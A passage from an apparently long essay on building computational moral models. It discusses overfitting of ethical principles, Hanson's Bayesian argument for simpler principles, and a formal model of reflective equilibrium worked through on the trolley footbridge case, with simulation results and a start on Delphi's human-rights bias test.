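Baumann's argument partly depends on whether such theses are true, but they matter less to a builder than to a philosopher. Two models that agree on every possible case can't disagree about a new one, so a builder who only wants verdicts can use either. The models may still explain their verdicts differently, which matters if the model has to give reasons or if someone later wants to revise it. The serious difficulty is that models that agree only on the cases judged so far may disagree about a new one.

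### How a close fit can make predictions worse

Choosing the model that fits the most judgments makes sense if all the judgments are correct, but it can lead to wrong decisions in new cases if some are not. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, illustrates the problem with curves. A polynomial with *n* adjustable numbers, or degrees of freedom, can pass exactly through any *n* measurements. If one measurement is wrong, the curve fits the error too and will probably miss the next point. Refitting the curve to include the new point produces a different curve, often with wilder swings, so more data need not make the predictions more accurate.

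In the hospital example, suppose the woman's real view is one hour per life, but she absent-mindedly answers "five hours" when asked about four lives. A cubic curve fits all four of her answers exactly, while the best-fitting straight line, *y* = 1.3*x* − 0.5, fits none.

| Lives saved | Her real view (hours) | Straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 94 |

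The straight line also leaves gaps between its predictions and her answers, which may prompt the builder to ask her again. The cubic leaves no gaps, so nothing suggests that an answer was wrong. Williamson thinks this is a large part of why scientists limit a model's flexibility, even if it then fits the data less closely.

Williamson thinks many philosophers treat a widely accepted verdict on one thought experiment as enough to refute a theory, then build a more complicated theory to fit that verdict. If the verdict was mistaken, they may have abandoned a true theory for good. He borrows the term "error-fragile" for methods in which one mistake can do so much damage.

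### Adding clauses to rescue a principle

In ethics, the extra degrees of freedom are usually clauses added to a principle. An ethicist proposes a principle, finds a case where it gives an unwelcome verdict, and adds an exception. Powers argues that this standard practice invites overfitting and that ethicists have no agreed way to guard against it. She counts 25 cases under "trolley problem" in the index of a 2022 book by the philosopher Frances Kamm, many with variations of their own. Writers on self-defence and moral responsibility also revise their theories to fit increasingly elaborate cases.

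Her example of an overfitted model comes from Kant. His principle that we must treat persons as ends, and never merely as means, does not mention gender. Yet he accepted that a husband is superior to his wife, and people around him found unequal marriage unremarkable. Adding a clause about husbands to the principle would make it match their judgment. Powers does not claim that Kant reasoned this way, but she uses the resulting model to illustrate four faults:

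- The clause has no basis except the judgment it accommodates.
- A builder who adds clauses this freely could fit any judgments at all, so the fit is no evidence for the model.
- The model makes bad predictions elsewhere, such as approving of unequal incomes.
- The clause hides a faulty judgment that would have conflicted with a more rigid model.

We can tell that the judgment about marriage was faulty because we already reject it. But a rigid model also conflicts with sound exceptions. Powers wants a model to forbid a surgeon from killing a healthy patient for his organs, and this judgment conflicts with "save the most lives" as clearly as unequal marriage conflicts with Kant's principle. A rigid model helps to find conflicts, but someone still has to decide whether the judgment or the principle is wrong.

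### Choosing better cases

Powers finds that several scientific remedies for overfitting work badly in ethics. Scientists can distrust a model whose predictions differ from those of most others. But moral models mostly give the same verdicts on easy cases, and where their verdicts differ, the number of models on each side doesn't show which verdict is right. She accepts simplicity as a tiebreaker, but only between models equal in every other relevant respect. Telling ethicists to use only correct verdicts wouldn't help, since it amounts to telling them to get better at ethics.

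Powers's own remedy is for ethicists to give priority to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. The rule "someone can harm one person to save many" generates both the switch and footbridge cases. Powers doubts that it covers Kamm's Tractor Case, in which a trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading for five people. Turning the trolley away from them makes it hit one person, and that collision stops the tractor. Powers suggests that if a model of harming one to save many gives a bad verdict here, perhaps nobody should have applied it to this case. A true moral law could not be defended this way, because it has no exceptions.

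This distinction is hard to apply. Someone who turns the trolley in the Tractor Case harms one person to save five, so the simple rule seems to generate the case after all. Powers accepts that an unusual case may be important for other reasons. But she gives no exact test for when a rule is too complex, so a builder could protect a favourite principle by calling every counterexample too strange to count.

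Her remedy also makes a model more reliable by narrowing the range of cases it covers. A case that differs in kind from the earlier ones may fall outside that range, where the model gives no useful verdict. Powers allows ethicists to keep several models for different purposes, even if the models contradict one another, as scientists sometimes do. But someone has to decide which model applies to the new case.

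### Hanson's argument for simpler principles

The economist Robin Hanson gives simplicity a larger role. In *Why Health Is Not Special* (2002), he asks how far to trust the common intuition that health care should follow different rules from other goods and services. He compares moral intuitions to data points and principles to curves. On this account, a person is in reflective equilibrium when they have found the principles that best explain their intuitions, allowing for error.

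Hanson uses Bayesian statistics to define the best explanation. Each set of principles has a *prior*, which is how plausible it was before considering intuitions about cases. Its *likelihood* is how probable those intuitions would be if the principles were true and people made mistakes at a certain rate. Multiplying the two gives each set a score. Simpler principles usually have higher priors. If mistakes are common, a few mismatches between principles and intuitions are unsurprising, so they give little reason to switch to more complicated principles. Hanson concludes that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the simpler the principles we should prefer.

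Hanson also looks for two signs of error that people can recognise without already knowing the right answer. One is that an intuition arose by historical accident, and the other is that it favours the person who holds it, or their group, without that person realising. He finds both in intuitions about health care. He argues that our ancestors looked after sick allies partly to show loyalty, and that care became a signal of loyalty only because it happened to be a rare and large expense. He therefore recommends finding principles that fit our intuitions in less suspect areas, then applying them to health care.

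The evolutionary story is speculative, and Hanson acknowledges that there is no widely accepted overall account of how health behaviour evolved. But his general argument doesn't depend on that story, because people could have other reasons to expect errors.

In the blog post *Minimal Morality*, Hanson considers what we should believe if our intuitions are extremely unreliable. He answers that it is usually good for people to get what they want, if nobody else cares. For example, someone who has dropped a pencil may pick it up. A reader objected that this is hardly a moral case. This is a serious problem, because people mostly want a moral model for cases in which somebody else does care. Hanson extends the pattern to conflicts by treating an outcome as better the more each person wants it, but this goes well beyond cases where nobody else cares.

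### A worked comparison

A small example shows how the error rate in people's judgments can change which model we should prefer. Suppose people have judged ten cases as permissible or wrong. A simple model matches eight of the judgments, while a complex model with six extra clauses matches all ten. Let *e* be the probability that any one judgment is mistaken.

If the complex model is true, all ten judgments are correct, which has a probability of (1 − *e*)¹⁰. If the simple model is true, eight are correct and two are mistaken, which has a probability of (1 − *e*)⁸*e*². Dividing the first by the second gives the strength of the evidence for the complex model:

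((1 − *e*)/*e*)²

Suppose each extra clause halves a model's prior plausibility. Six extra clauses reduce it by a factor of 2⁶, or 64, so we divide the evidence by 64 to get the final odds.

| Error rate | Evidence for the complex model | Final odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 361 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 for the complex model |
| 0.11 (one in nine) | 64 to 1 | even |
| 0.30 | 5.4 to 1 | about 12 to 1 for the simple model |
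| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 64 to 1 for the simple model |

If people's judgments have an error rate of 0.3, we would expect even a perfect model to disagree with about three in ten of them, so two mismatches don't justify adding six clauses. At an error rate of 0.5, the judgments are no better than coin tosses and are no evidence for either model.

The result also depends on how much each clause lowers a model's prior, which is a matter of choice. If each clause divided the prior by four instead of two, the odds would be even at an error rate of about 0.015, and the simple model would be more probable at any higher rate.

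More data can also reverse the result. Suppose the simple model matches 80 of 100 judgments, and the same six clauses account for the other 20. Even at an error rate of 0.3, the final odds favor the complex model by more than 350,000 to 1. Hanson's principle therefore matters most when judgments are few, as in much of philosophy. It is a weaker reason for simplicity in a system trained on a million judgments, unless most of the errors have a common cause.

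### When errors have a common cause

The most important assumption in this calculation is that errors are independent, so that one mistaken judgment doesn't make another more likely. Suppose the two judgments the simple model misses come from a single bias, so that they are either both right or both wrong. They would count as one piece of evidence, and the complex model's advantage would be (1 − *e*)/*e* rather than its square. At an error rate of 0.05, that is only 19 to 1, and after dividing by 64, the simple model is favored by 3.4 to 1.

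A shared bias can also affect the eight judgments that both models match. Suppose a third model contradicts all eight. If each judgment independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the evidence against the third model is 19⁸ to 1, or about 17 billion to 1. If all eight come from one source that is wrong 5% of the time, the evidence is only 19 to 1. Preferring simplicity doesn't help, because a biased pattern can be very simple. "Wives should obey their husbands" is a short rule that would once have fitted many people's judgments.

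Asking more people doesn't solve the problem if they share the bias. Williamson argues that some mistaken verdicts come from mental shortcuts that all humans use. Thinking harder about the case may just mean applying the same shortcut more carefully. He compares these mistakes to an experiment that gives the same wrong result in every laboratory because its design has a hidden flaw. Hanson allows for correlated errors in his account of curve-fitting and proposes relying on intuitions from a different area, but this works only if the bias doesn't affect that area too.

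### Is simplicity a sign of truth?

Portmore (2023), in *Moral Theory*, denies that simplicity is itself a virtue in a theory and recognises only four explanatory virtues: modesty, coherence, unifying power and predictive power. He agrees that a theory should neither overfit nor underfit the data. On his view, a clause about husbands could still count against a theory because it unifies nothing and predicts badly, but a clause that ties many cases together might improve it.

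Portmore also holds that we are justified in believing that things are as they seem until we have grounds for doubt. In the worked comparison, someone who took his side would start with a low error rate and would not apply a fixed penalty for every clause, and both choices favor the complex model. But if clauses carry no penalty, the model that fits more judgments wins at any error rate below 0.5, however contrived it is. The other theoretical virtues Portmore accepts would have to keep a contrived model from winning.

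*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, a chapter in a book on scientific reasoning, treats simplicity as a stand-in for the background facts that actually justify choosing one theory over another. For instance, a scientist who draws a straight line through some measurements may already know that similar quantities are proportional to each other. If the same holds in ethics, the builder shouldn't penalise every added clause equally. People already have reason to think that consent matters and shoe colour doesn't, so a clause about shoe colour should carry a much larger penalty than one about consent. Zhao goes further in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, arguing that the most natural justification for seeking simple moral theories presupposes moral realism.

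Simplicity is also hard to measure. Williamson points out that a sine wave has fewer adjustable numbers than a cubic curve, three rather than four, but can fit almost any data if its frequency is high enough. Counting the clauses in a moral principle is an even rougher measure. "Never use a person as a means" looks like one clause, but Thomson needed a separate test to say what counts as using someone.

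Another objection is that moral truth may be complicated. Ross thought there were several basic duties, and particularists don't expect any list of principles to be enough. However, a simple model can predict better than a complex one even if the truth is complex, because errors in a small set of data affect it less. In the hospital example, even if the woman's real view were slightly curved, a straight line might still be the better choice with four answers. With 400 answers, the builder would have enough data to look for the curve.

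A builder with plenty of data could also do without principles. A nearest-neighbour method finds, say, the ten judged cases most similar to the new one and returns the most common verdict among them. Averaging reduces the effect of individual mistakes, and the builder doesn't have to assume that morality is simple. But the method needs a measure of similarity, which depends on what is morally relevant. It also works poorly for a case that differs in kind from all the others, because even the nearest neighbours are not very similar to it.

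### Can anyone measure the error rate?

A reader of *Minimal Morality* objected that an error rate makes sense only if there is an objective standard of accuracy. Because people's intuitions vary with the wording of a question and differ greatly within and between cultures, Hanson infers that errors are common. This is evidence of instability and disagreement, which are not quite the same as error.

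Still, inconsistent answers can show a minimum error rate even when nobody knows the right answer. In the experiment about deaths and lives saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble under one wording and 79% under the other. If the gamble was the right choice, 68% of the first group and 21% of the second were wrong, an average of 44.5%. If it was the wrong choice, an average of 55.5% were wrong. So at least 44% of the answers were mistaken, assuming that the wording makes no moral difference and that only one option is right. If both options are permissible, neither group made a mistake.

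There is no similar way to set a maximum error rate, because people can give the same answer every time, agree with everyone they know, and still be wrong. In the kidney studies, people departed from their usual answers on controversial pairs 10–18% of the time. If each pair has one right answer, this suggests that single answers are wrong at least that often. The two models in the worked comparison are equally good at an error rate of 11%, which is within that range, so a modest disagreement about the error rate could change which model is judged better.

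### Must a theory fit controversial intuitions?

A model could leave out some intuitions altogether. A theorist who tries to fit all their own intuitions may produce a moral theory that nobody else has reason to accept. Fitting majority opinion avoids this, but majorities can change within a few years, as they have on same-sex marriage in the United States. It would be strange if the best moral theory changed with them.

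A stricter proposal would require a theory to fit only the intuitions that almost everyone shares, such as that we should sometimes help people and that killing is sometimes wrong. Supporters can appeal to science, where a theory doesn't have to explain an observation that other researchers can't reproduce. The proposal also reduces the risk of overfitting, because it removes many of the cases that lead ethicists to add clauses to their theories.

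Many more models fit if the data include only intuitions that almost everyone shares. In the survey of 42 countries, support for the sacrifice ranged from 51% in the footbridge case to 81% in the switch case. If "almost everyone" means 95%, none of the survey's trolley cases count, and all the principles that give different answers to them fit the data equally well. Almost everyone agrees that killing is sometimes wrong, but hospitals already know that without a model.

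A builder could instead give controversial intuitions less weight. If a case has one right answer and people split 51 to 49, at least 49% of them are wrong, so a randomly chosen person's judgment provides almost no evidence. The odds in favour of the majority view are at most 51 to 49, or 1.04 to 1. They rise to 4.3 to 1 when the split is 81 to 19, and to 99 to 1 when only 1% of people disagree. These figures assume that the majority is right, so they overstate the evidence if it may be wrong. Counting every respondent separately would make even a narrow majority look decisive in a large survey, but this works only if respondents' errors are independent.

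People may also have reasons to discount a particular intuition. The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene argues that many people condemn the push in the footbridge case because it involves physical force, which he considers morally irrelevant. If he is right about both the psychology and the ethics, even a unanimous verdict against the push would carry little weight. But the claim that force is irrelevant is itself a moral judgment, and one could ask how many people share it.

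### When the remaining models disagree

A builder can keep the model that comes second. At an error rate of 0.3, the complex model in the worked comparison still has about a 1 in 13 chance of being the right one of the two. If both models give the same verdict on a new case, the builder doesn't need to choose between them, although both could be wrong. If the verdicts differ, the builder can report both with their odds or ask people to judge the case.

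The most useful cases to ask about are those on which the models disagree. At an error rate of 0.3, each new independent judgment that matches only the complex model multiplies its odds by 2.3, so three in a row would be just enough to put it ahead. At an error rate of 0.05, a single judgment multiplies the odds by 19. But if a case is so unfamiliar that nobody has an intuition about it, it adds no evidence, and the choice depends on how well each model fits other cases and how heavily the builder thinks an extra clause should be penalized.

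## How would a moral model correct itself?

Asking people about more cases can help a builder choose between models, but some of the answers will conflict with principles that have worked well so far. The builder must then revise either the principle or the judgment. GenEth always revised the principle, so it had no way to identify a mistaken judgment. Always revising the judgment would be no better, because no case could then count against a principle. Reflective equilibrium is the best-known method for deciding which to revise in each conflict.

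### From Rawls's judges to reflective equilibrium

Delphi's builders trace their method to the first version of Rawls's, which worked mostly from judgments to principles. In "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), Rawls imagined a group of competent judges, people of ordinary intelligence who know the relevant facts, listen to reasons and can imagine other people's interests. The philosopher looks for principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the judgments these people make calmly and confidently. But Rawls also allowed for principles to change judgments. When judges see that a principle conflicts with some of their verdicts, they may come to feel that the verdicts were mistaken, and Rawls counts this in the principle's favour.

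The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the adjustment fully mutual in a 1955 book about logic and induction. He argued that the rules of inference and the particular inferences we accept justify each other by agreeing. When a rule and an inference clash, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. Goodman admitted that this was circular but thought the circularity harmless, since nothing else could justify either.

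Rawls brought this idea into ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his account, a person compares considered judgments about justice with several proposed conceptions of it and adjusts each to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beliefs at every level are open to revision, whereas some rival views treat a few moral beliefs as fixed and build everything else on them.

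### Narrow and wide equilibrium

A narrow equilibrium includes only moral judgments and principles. For example, someone who permits turning the trolley but not pushing someone in front of it could adopt a principle that bans using personal force against a victim.

In a wide equilibrium, which the philosopher Norman Daniels described in 1979, the judgments and principles must also fit the person's background theories, such as psychology, social science and general views about the purpose of morality. Evidence that the order of the cases changes people's answers then becomes relevant, as does Greene's argument that physical force explains the intuition about the push without justifying it. The person may keep the ban but needs to answer Greene's argument.

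Wide equilibrium takes more work to implement, because the builder has to supply the background theories and determine how they bear on each judgment. Its advantage is that facts about how people arrived at a judgment can count against that judgment.

### Commitments and theories

Descriptions of reflective equilibrium long relied on words such as "fit" and "coherence", which are too vague to program. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) replaced them with definitions a computer can apply. Their program simulates one person revising their views on a topic. The theory it ends with could serve as a moral model, though the program isn't one.

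The topic consists of a fixed pool of sentences, each paired with its negation, and a fixed list of which sentences imply which others. A pool about trolley cases might include "pushing the man is wrong" and "we must save as many lives as possible".

The person's commitments, *C*, are the sentences they currently accept, and *C*₀ is the set they start with. The person can leave some questions open. They cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but they can contradict themselves less obviously, for instance by accepting a principle and rejecting something it implies.

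A theory, *T*, is also a set of sentences from the pool. Beisbart and colleagues call these sentences the theory's principles. A theory must be fully consistent. Its content is everything that follows from its principles, including the principles themselves. Any sentence in the pool can be a principle, even a verdict on a single case.

### Three measures and a total score

The first measure, account, is the degree to which a theory's content matches the person's commitments. The program goes through the pool pair by pair and adds up penalties:

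- 1 if the theory and the commitments contradict each other
- 1 if the person has a commitment but the theory leaves the question open
- 0.3 if the theory settles the question but the person has no commitment
- 0 if they agree or both leave the question open

With *N* pairs in the pool,

account(*C*, *T*) = 1 − (total penalty / *N*)²

Because of the square, a small mismatch costs very little and each further one costs more.

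Faithfulness compares the current commitments with the original ones. The penalty is 1 for each original commitment that the person has dropped or reversed, while new commitments cost nothing:

faithfulness(*C* | *C*₀) = 1 − (total penalty / *N*)²

Beisbart and colleagues give two reasons for including faithfulness to a person's original commitments in their model. Those commitments may have some credibility of their own, and a person who abandoned all of them would have changed the subject.

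Systematicity depends only on the theory, and rewards having few principles with many consequences:

systematicity(*T*) = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences in the content)²

A theory with no principles scores 0. The total score, which the paper calls the achievement function, is a weighted sum:

*Z*(*C*, *T* | *C*₀) = αA · account(*C*, *T*) + αS · systematicity(*T*) + αF · faithfulness(*C* | *C*₀)

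The weights αA, αS and αF can't be negative, and they add up to 1.

### Revising theory and commitments in turn

The program then alternates between two kinds of revision:

1. Start with the commitments *C*₀ and any theory.
2. Keep the commitments fixed and choose the consistent theory that gives the highest *Z*.
3. Keep the new theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest *Z*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither changes anything.

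If several options tie for the highest score, the program keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random.

Beisbart and colleagues proved that this process always reaches a fixed point, where it stops. The program makes a change only if the change raises the score, so it can never return to an earlier state. Since a finite pool allows only finitely many states, the process must eventually stop.

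The process can stop without reaching a full equilibrium. A full equilibrium also requires that no other combination of commitments and theory has a higher score, and that the theory implies every commitment and nothing else. Beisbart and colleagues also define a weaker kind, which needs the highest score but only requires the theory and the commitments to be consistent with each other.

### The footbridge case, worked by hand

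Four sentences and their negations are enough to show how the weights work:

- The rule: a bystander may do whatever leaves the fewest people dead.
- Turning the trolley in the switch case is permissible.
- Turning the trolley in the loop case is permissible.
- Pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong.

The rule implies the judgments on the switch and the loop, but it also implies that the push is not wrong. The person starts with Thomson's 1985 judgments on all three cases and no opinion about the rule, so only their judgment about the push conflicts with the rule.

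The two serious candidates for a theory are the rule alone and a list of the three judgments. Every other possible theory scores lower than the rule or the list at each step below.

In the first step, the commitments stay fixed. The rule contradicts the judgment about the push, which adds a penalty of 1, and the person has no commitment to the rule, which adds 0.3. The rule's account is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894. The list matches all three judgments, but it implies that the rule is false. The person has no commitment on that either, which adds 0.3, so the list's account is 1 − (0.3/4)² = 0.994. The rule is a single principle, so its systematicity is 1. The list has three principles and a content of four sentences, so its systematicity is 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75.

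The last two columns use different weights, in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues used the first set in their own examples.

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score at 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Score at 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | **0.963** | 0.952 |
| List | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.861 | **0.972** |

With the first set of weights, the person adopts the rule as their theory and then reconsiders their commitments. Accepting the rule as a commitment does not lower the total. If they still believe the push is wrong, account is 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375, and the total is 0.978. If they reverse that judgment, account rises to 1, faithfulness falls to 0.9375, and the total is 0.994. Because the second total is higher, the person now believes that pushing the man is permissible.

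With the second set, the person adopts the list. They keep all three of their original judgments and add the commitment that the rule is false, which brings the total to 0.975.

Further rounds change nothing in either case. Both results are full equilibria for their weights, although the two runs started from the same judgments and ended with opposite verdicts on the push.

Other weights lead to worse results. At 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, the person adopts the rule but still judges the push to be wrong, because reversing that judgment would lose more through faithfulness than it would gain through account. The rule and the judgment contradict each other. No other state scores higher than this one, at 0.9875, so the process has found the best state without reaching an equilibrium.

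With values of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, the process settles on the list, which scores 0.9625. The rule with a reversed judgment would score higher, at 0.975, but the person would have to change the theory and the commitments together to reach it, and the process changes only one at a time.

The result also depends on which sentences are in the pool. Suppose the builder adds Thomson's own principle about redirecting threats and treats it as implying all three of her judgments. Because this single principle matches everything, the process ends with a perfect score of 1 under either of the first two sets of weights, and the person gives up nothing. The program couldn't have produced this principle, so Thomson had to think of it first.

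The program would give the same perfect score to a contrived sentence that implied the three judgments, because it counts principles without measuring their length or complexity. The systematicity measure therefore does little to prevent overfitting. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving overly complicated sentences out of the pool, but then the builder has to decide which sentences are too complicated.

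### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues tested the process on a pool of seven sentences and their negations. With their own weights and 500 random sets of starting commitments, 95% of the end points had the highest possible score. When they instead varied the weights at random, 88% did.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran a much broader test in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They generated 200 random networks of implications among six to nine sentences and their negations, paired each network with 20 random sets of starting commitments, and combined every pair with 36 sets of weights. They also tried a version in which the person can change their mind about only one sentence per step, which is closer to how people reason and needs much less computing.

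| Share of end points | Original version | One sentence per step |
|---|---|---|
| Had the highest possible score | 76% | 33% |
| Consistent commitments, from a consistent start | 96% | 96% |
| Consistent commitments, from an inconsistent start | 46% | 45% |
| Full equilibrium | 9% | 5% |

The chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports that the original process usually found the best-scoring state. However, the process removed contradictions less than half the time. A better search would hardly have helped, because only 50% of the best-scoring states that followed from inconsistent starting commitments were consistent. In the footbridge example at 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, for instance, the best-scoring state contains a contradiction.

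The averages hide large differences between weights. This table shows how often the original process turned an inconsistent starting point into a consistent end point:

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Became consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |

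The weights that Beisbart and colleagues chose lie between the rows with 62% and 81%, so their version did considerably better than the average of 46%. Raising the weight on account helps most, because theories are always consistent, so commitments that match a theory must be consistent too. But it also tends to make the process miss the best state more often, so no set of weights is best in every respect.

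Freivogel and Cacean also replaced the squared fraction in the formulas with the plain fraction. In this linear version, each sentence affects the score separately. Bringing a commitment into line with the theory adds to the score in proportion to αA and subtracts at most an amount proportional to αF. They proved that if αA is larger than αF, every best-scoring state is a full equilibrium. If αF is larger, the best-scoring states keep every original commitment, even if those commitments contradict each other.

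These starting points were random sets of sentences, so the percentages describe the procedure, not how often real people would correct themselves. The pools were also tiny. Freivogel and Cacean mention that the philosopher Tanja Rechnitzer's reconstruction of Thomson's later trolley argument needs 25 sentences. A person can accept, reject or leave open each one, so there are 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) possible sets of commitments to compare at every revision. The one-sentence version could handle a pool of that size, but it found the best state only a third of the time on small pools and did worse as they grew.

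### Dellsén's probabilistic version

In the formal model, a person either has a commitment or doesn't, and all commitments count equally. But people are surer of some judgments than others, and Goodman expected them to give up the weaker ones first. Beisbart and colleagues say their measures could include these differences in confidence.

In *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium*, Dellsén starts with judgments, which he treats as credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. People *accept* theories, meaning that they use them as premises when they reason about a subject. Unlike credence, acceptance does not come in degrees.

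Dellsén shows why we can't simply accept every claim whose credence reaches some threshold, such as 0.75. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.8 in each of two independent claims. They would accept each claim but not the two together, because their credence in the combination is only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This makes no sense, because anyone who uses both claims as premises is already using the combination.

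He proposes comparing comprehensive theories instead, meaning theories that answer every question the person has about the subject. In reflective equilibrium, the person's credences obey the laws of probability, and the person accepts only what follows from the theory they consider most probable. What they accept can't contain a contradiction, because it all comes from a single consistent theory.

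Suppose a person gives a credence of 0.40 to a complete utilitarian theory, which permits the push, and credences of 0.35 to a theory based on rights and 0.25 to one based on personal force, which both forbid it. The utilitarian theory is the most probable, so the person accepts that the push is permissible, even though their credence that it is wrong is still 0.60. Dellsén regards this as an advantage, since philosophers often accept an implausible verdict because the theory behind it is good overall. His account doesn't require them to become more confident in the verdict. Beisbart and colleagues' model, by contrast, includes no record that a person who reversed a judgment had doubted the new one.

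Dellsén is mainly concerned with what to accept in order to understand a subject. A machine that used his rule to choose actions would push the man even though it calculated that this was probably wrong.

The result can also depend on which questions a theory has to cover. Suppose the person starts to wonder whether animal deaths count, and utilitarian theories divide equally on this while the rights theory allows only one answer. Utilitarianism then splits into two complete theories at 0.20 each, which makes the rights theory the most probable at 0.35. The person now accepts that the push is wrong, even though they have learned nothing new about pushing people.

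Dellsén's version has no weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness. A preference for simple theories would have to be part of the credences, as in Hanson's treatment of curve-fitting. Dellsén also describes only the end state and deliberately leaves open how a person should reach it, so a builder would still need a procedure for turning people's conflicting credences into coherent ones.

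### Bad starting judgments

The oldest objection to reflective equilibrium is that it starts from judgments that may be worthless. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace it to R. M. Hare in 1973 and Peter Singer in 1974, who replied to Rawls that prejudice, religious upbringing and unexamined dogma shape many moral intuitions. Singer later added evidence from neuroscience and evolutionary psychology. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, credits a related worry to Singer and to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, and sums it up as "garbage in – garbage out". People can make their views consistent with small changes, so coherence gives them little reason to make larger ones.

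The formal model makes the objection precise. Suppose a person believes that husbands should rule their wives, accepts everything in the pool that follows from this, and has no other commitments. A theory with that single principle implies all their commitments and nothing else. Account, systematicity and faithfulness are then all 1, so the total score is 1 whatever the weights, and the person is in full equilibrium before revising anything.

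Freivogel tested how conservative the process is by comparing it with two simple strategies. One finds a minimal set of axioms for the starting commitments and then adjusts the commitments to match what the axioms imply. The other keeps the starting commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random. Across 11,250 set-ups, the process did better or worse than these strategies depending on the weights, and it did well when account and systematicity had most of the weight. He concludes that the method need not be too conservative, which answers the complaint that people would hardly move from their starting views. But the man who thinks husbands should rule wouldn't move at all, and moving further from starting views is only an improvement if the new views are better.

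Another reply is to filter the judgments first, as Rawls did by admitting only considered judgments. But prejudices can pass through his filters, and not all the filters are neutral. According to Beisbart and Brun, excluding judgments people make when upset may already take sides on a moral question. Someone angered by a cruel act may be judging it well.

Beisbart and Brun prefer wide equilibrium. A person's background theories should include an account of when intuitions are reliable, to help decide which ones to discard. In the marriage example, the pool might gain the sentences "women reason as well as men" and "nobody should rule over an adult who reasons equally well". If the person accepts both, their views conflict, and the process has something to correct. But somebody still has to supply those sentences, and the weights still determine which commitments survive.

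Singer replied to earlier defenders of wide equilibrium that a method which lets people discard any intuition is no longer distinctive, because it only tells them to believe whatever seems best overall. Beisbart and Brun answer that the method still rules out any belief that is beyond revision, and that it requires a person's commitments to agree with a systematic theory. They don't think a general theory of justification has to say which intuitions are trustworthy. Philosophers can reasonably leave that question to others, but someone building a moral model has to answer it.

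The critics have a similar problem. Singer relies on what he calls "rational intuitions" about basic moral principles. In 1980, the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett objected to Goodman that people may be content with the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. To show that this was a problem, they had to call the fallacy obviously invalid. We can at least test the gambler's fallacy by tossing a coin many times and counting the results, but we have no similar test for the claim that the push is permissible.

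### Several equilibria

One set of starting judgments can lead to more than one end point. In an example from Beisbart and colleagues, a person accepts five unconnected sentences. Each of two incompatible principles implies three of them and contradicts a fourth. The two principles are equally good, so the program picks one at random, and either choice leads to a full equilibrium.

Such ties are common. For the original version of the model, Freivogel and Cacean found 714,584 best-scoring states in about 144,000 set-ups, or roughly five per set-up. The process could stop at about three different states per set-up. Some of these may differ only on minor points, but two runs of the same program on the same judgments could produce opposite verdicts on a case.

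A philosopher may accept that the process can end in more than one theory. Beisbart and Brun treat reflective equilibrium as a matter of degree and as a way of understanding a subject, and people can understand a subject through more than one good theory. But a hospital with one kidney to give can't follow two theories that recommend different patients. The model's builder could run every branch and see which verdicts appear in all of them. Those verdicts don't depend on random choices, although they still depend on the starting judgments and the weights.

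### Who sets the weights?

In the footbridge example, the weights alone determined whether it is wrong to push the man. Beisbart and colleagues don't claim to know the right weights. They suggest that the method may require particular weights, that the weights may depend on the topic, or that each person may choose their own. If people choose their own, the method can accommodate many ways of reasoning but gives little definite advice.

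The researchers suggest looking for the weights that give the most plausible results. This would be circular for a builder who wants to correct people's moral judgments, because people would use those same judgments to decide which results are plausible. Someone certain that the push is wrong would reject any weights that permit it.

Freivogel and Cacean recommend giving account more weight than faithfulness, since this helps remove contradictions. Consistency is a good reason to exclude weights that leave a person contradicting themselves. But it isn't a reason to choose one of the first two sets of weights in the footbridge example over the other, because both lead to consistent views.

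We need to justify the penalty of 0.3 and the squared fraction as well as the weights, because reflective equilibrium requires neither. With weights of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, the best state in the footbridge example is the rule with a reversed judgment. If we keep those weights but use plain fractions instead of squares, the best state is the list, and the push counts as wrong again.

A builder who can't justify exact weights can at least check whether they affect the result. Beisbart and colleagues proved that if several sets of weights have the same best states, so does every mixture of them, so the builder only needs to test the extremes of a plausible range. With Thomson's principle in the pool, the best state is the same for all positive weights, and the push is wrong. Without it, the verdict depends on how much weight the builder gives to people's original judgments, and the formal model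 cannot determine that weight.

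## What happened when correction was built into working systems?

The builder of a working system has to decide the weights. The system needs a way to detect errors and something to change when it finds one, and somebody has to supply the standard for what counts as an error. Delphi had learned from crowdworkers' judgments and could have picked up their prejudices too. Its builders tried two ways of correcting it.

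### Testing Delphi against human rights

Jiang and colleagues wanted a measure of prejudice that didn't depend on crowdworkers. They combined each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with each of 213 identities, such as "women", "homeless people" and "people from North Korea". This produced 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group has every right, so they counted any disagreement with a statement as an error.

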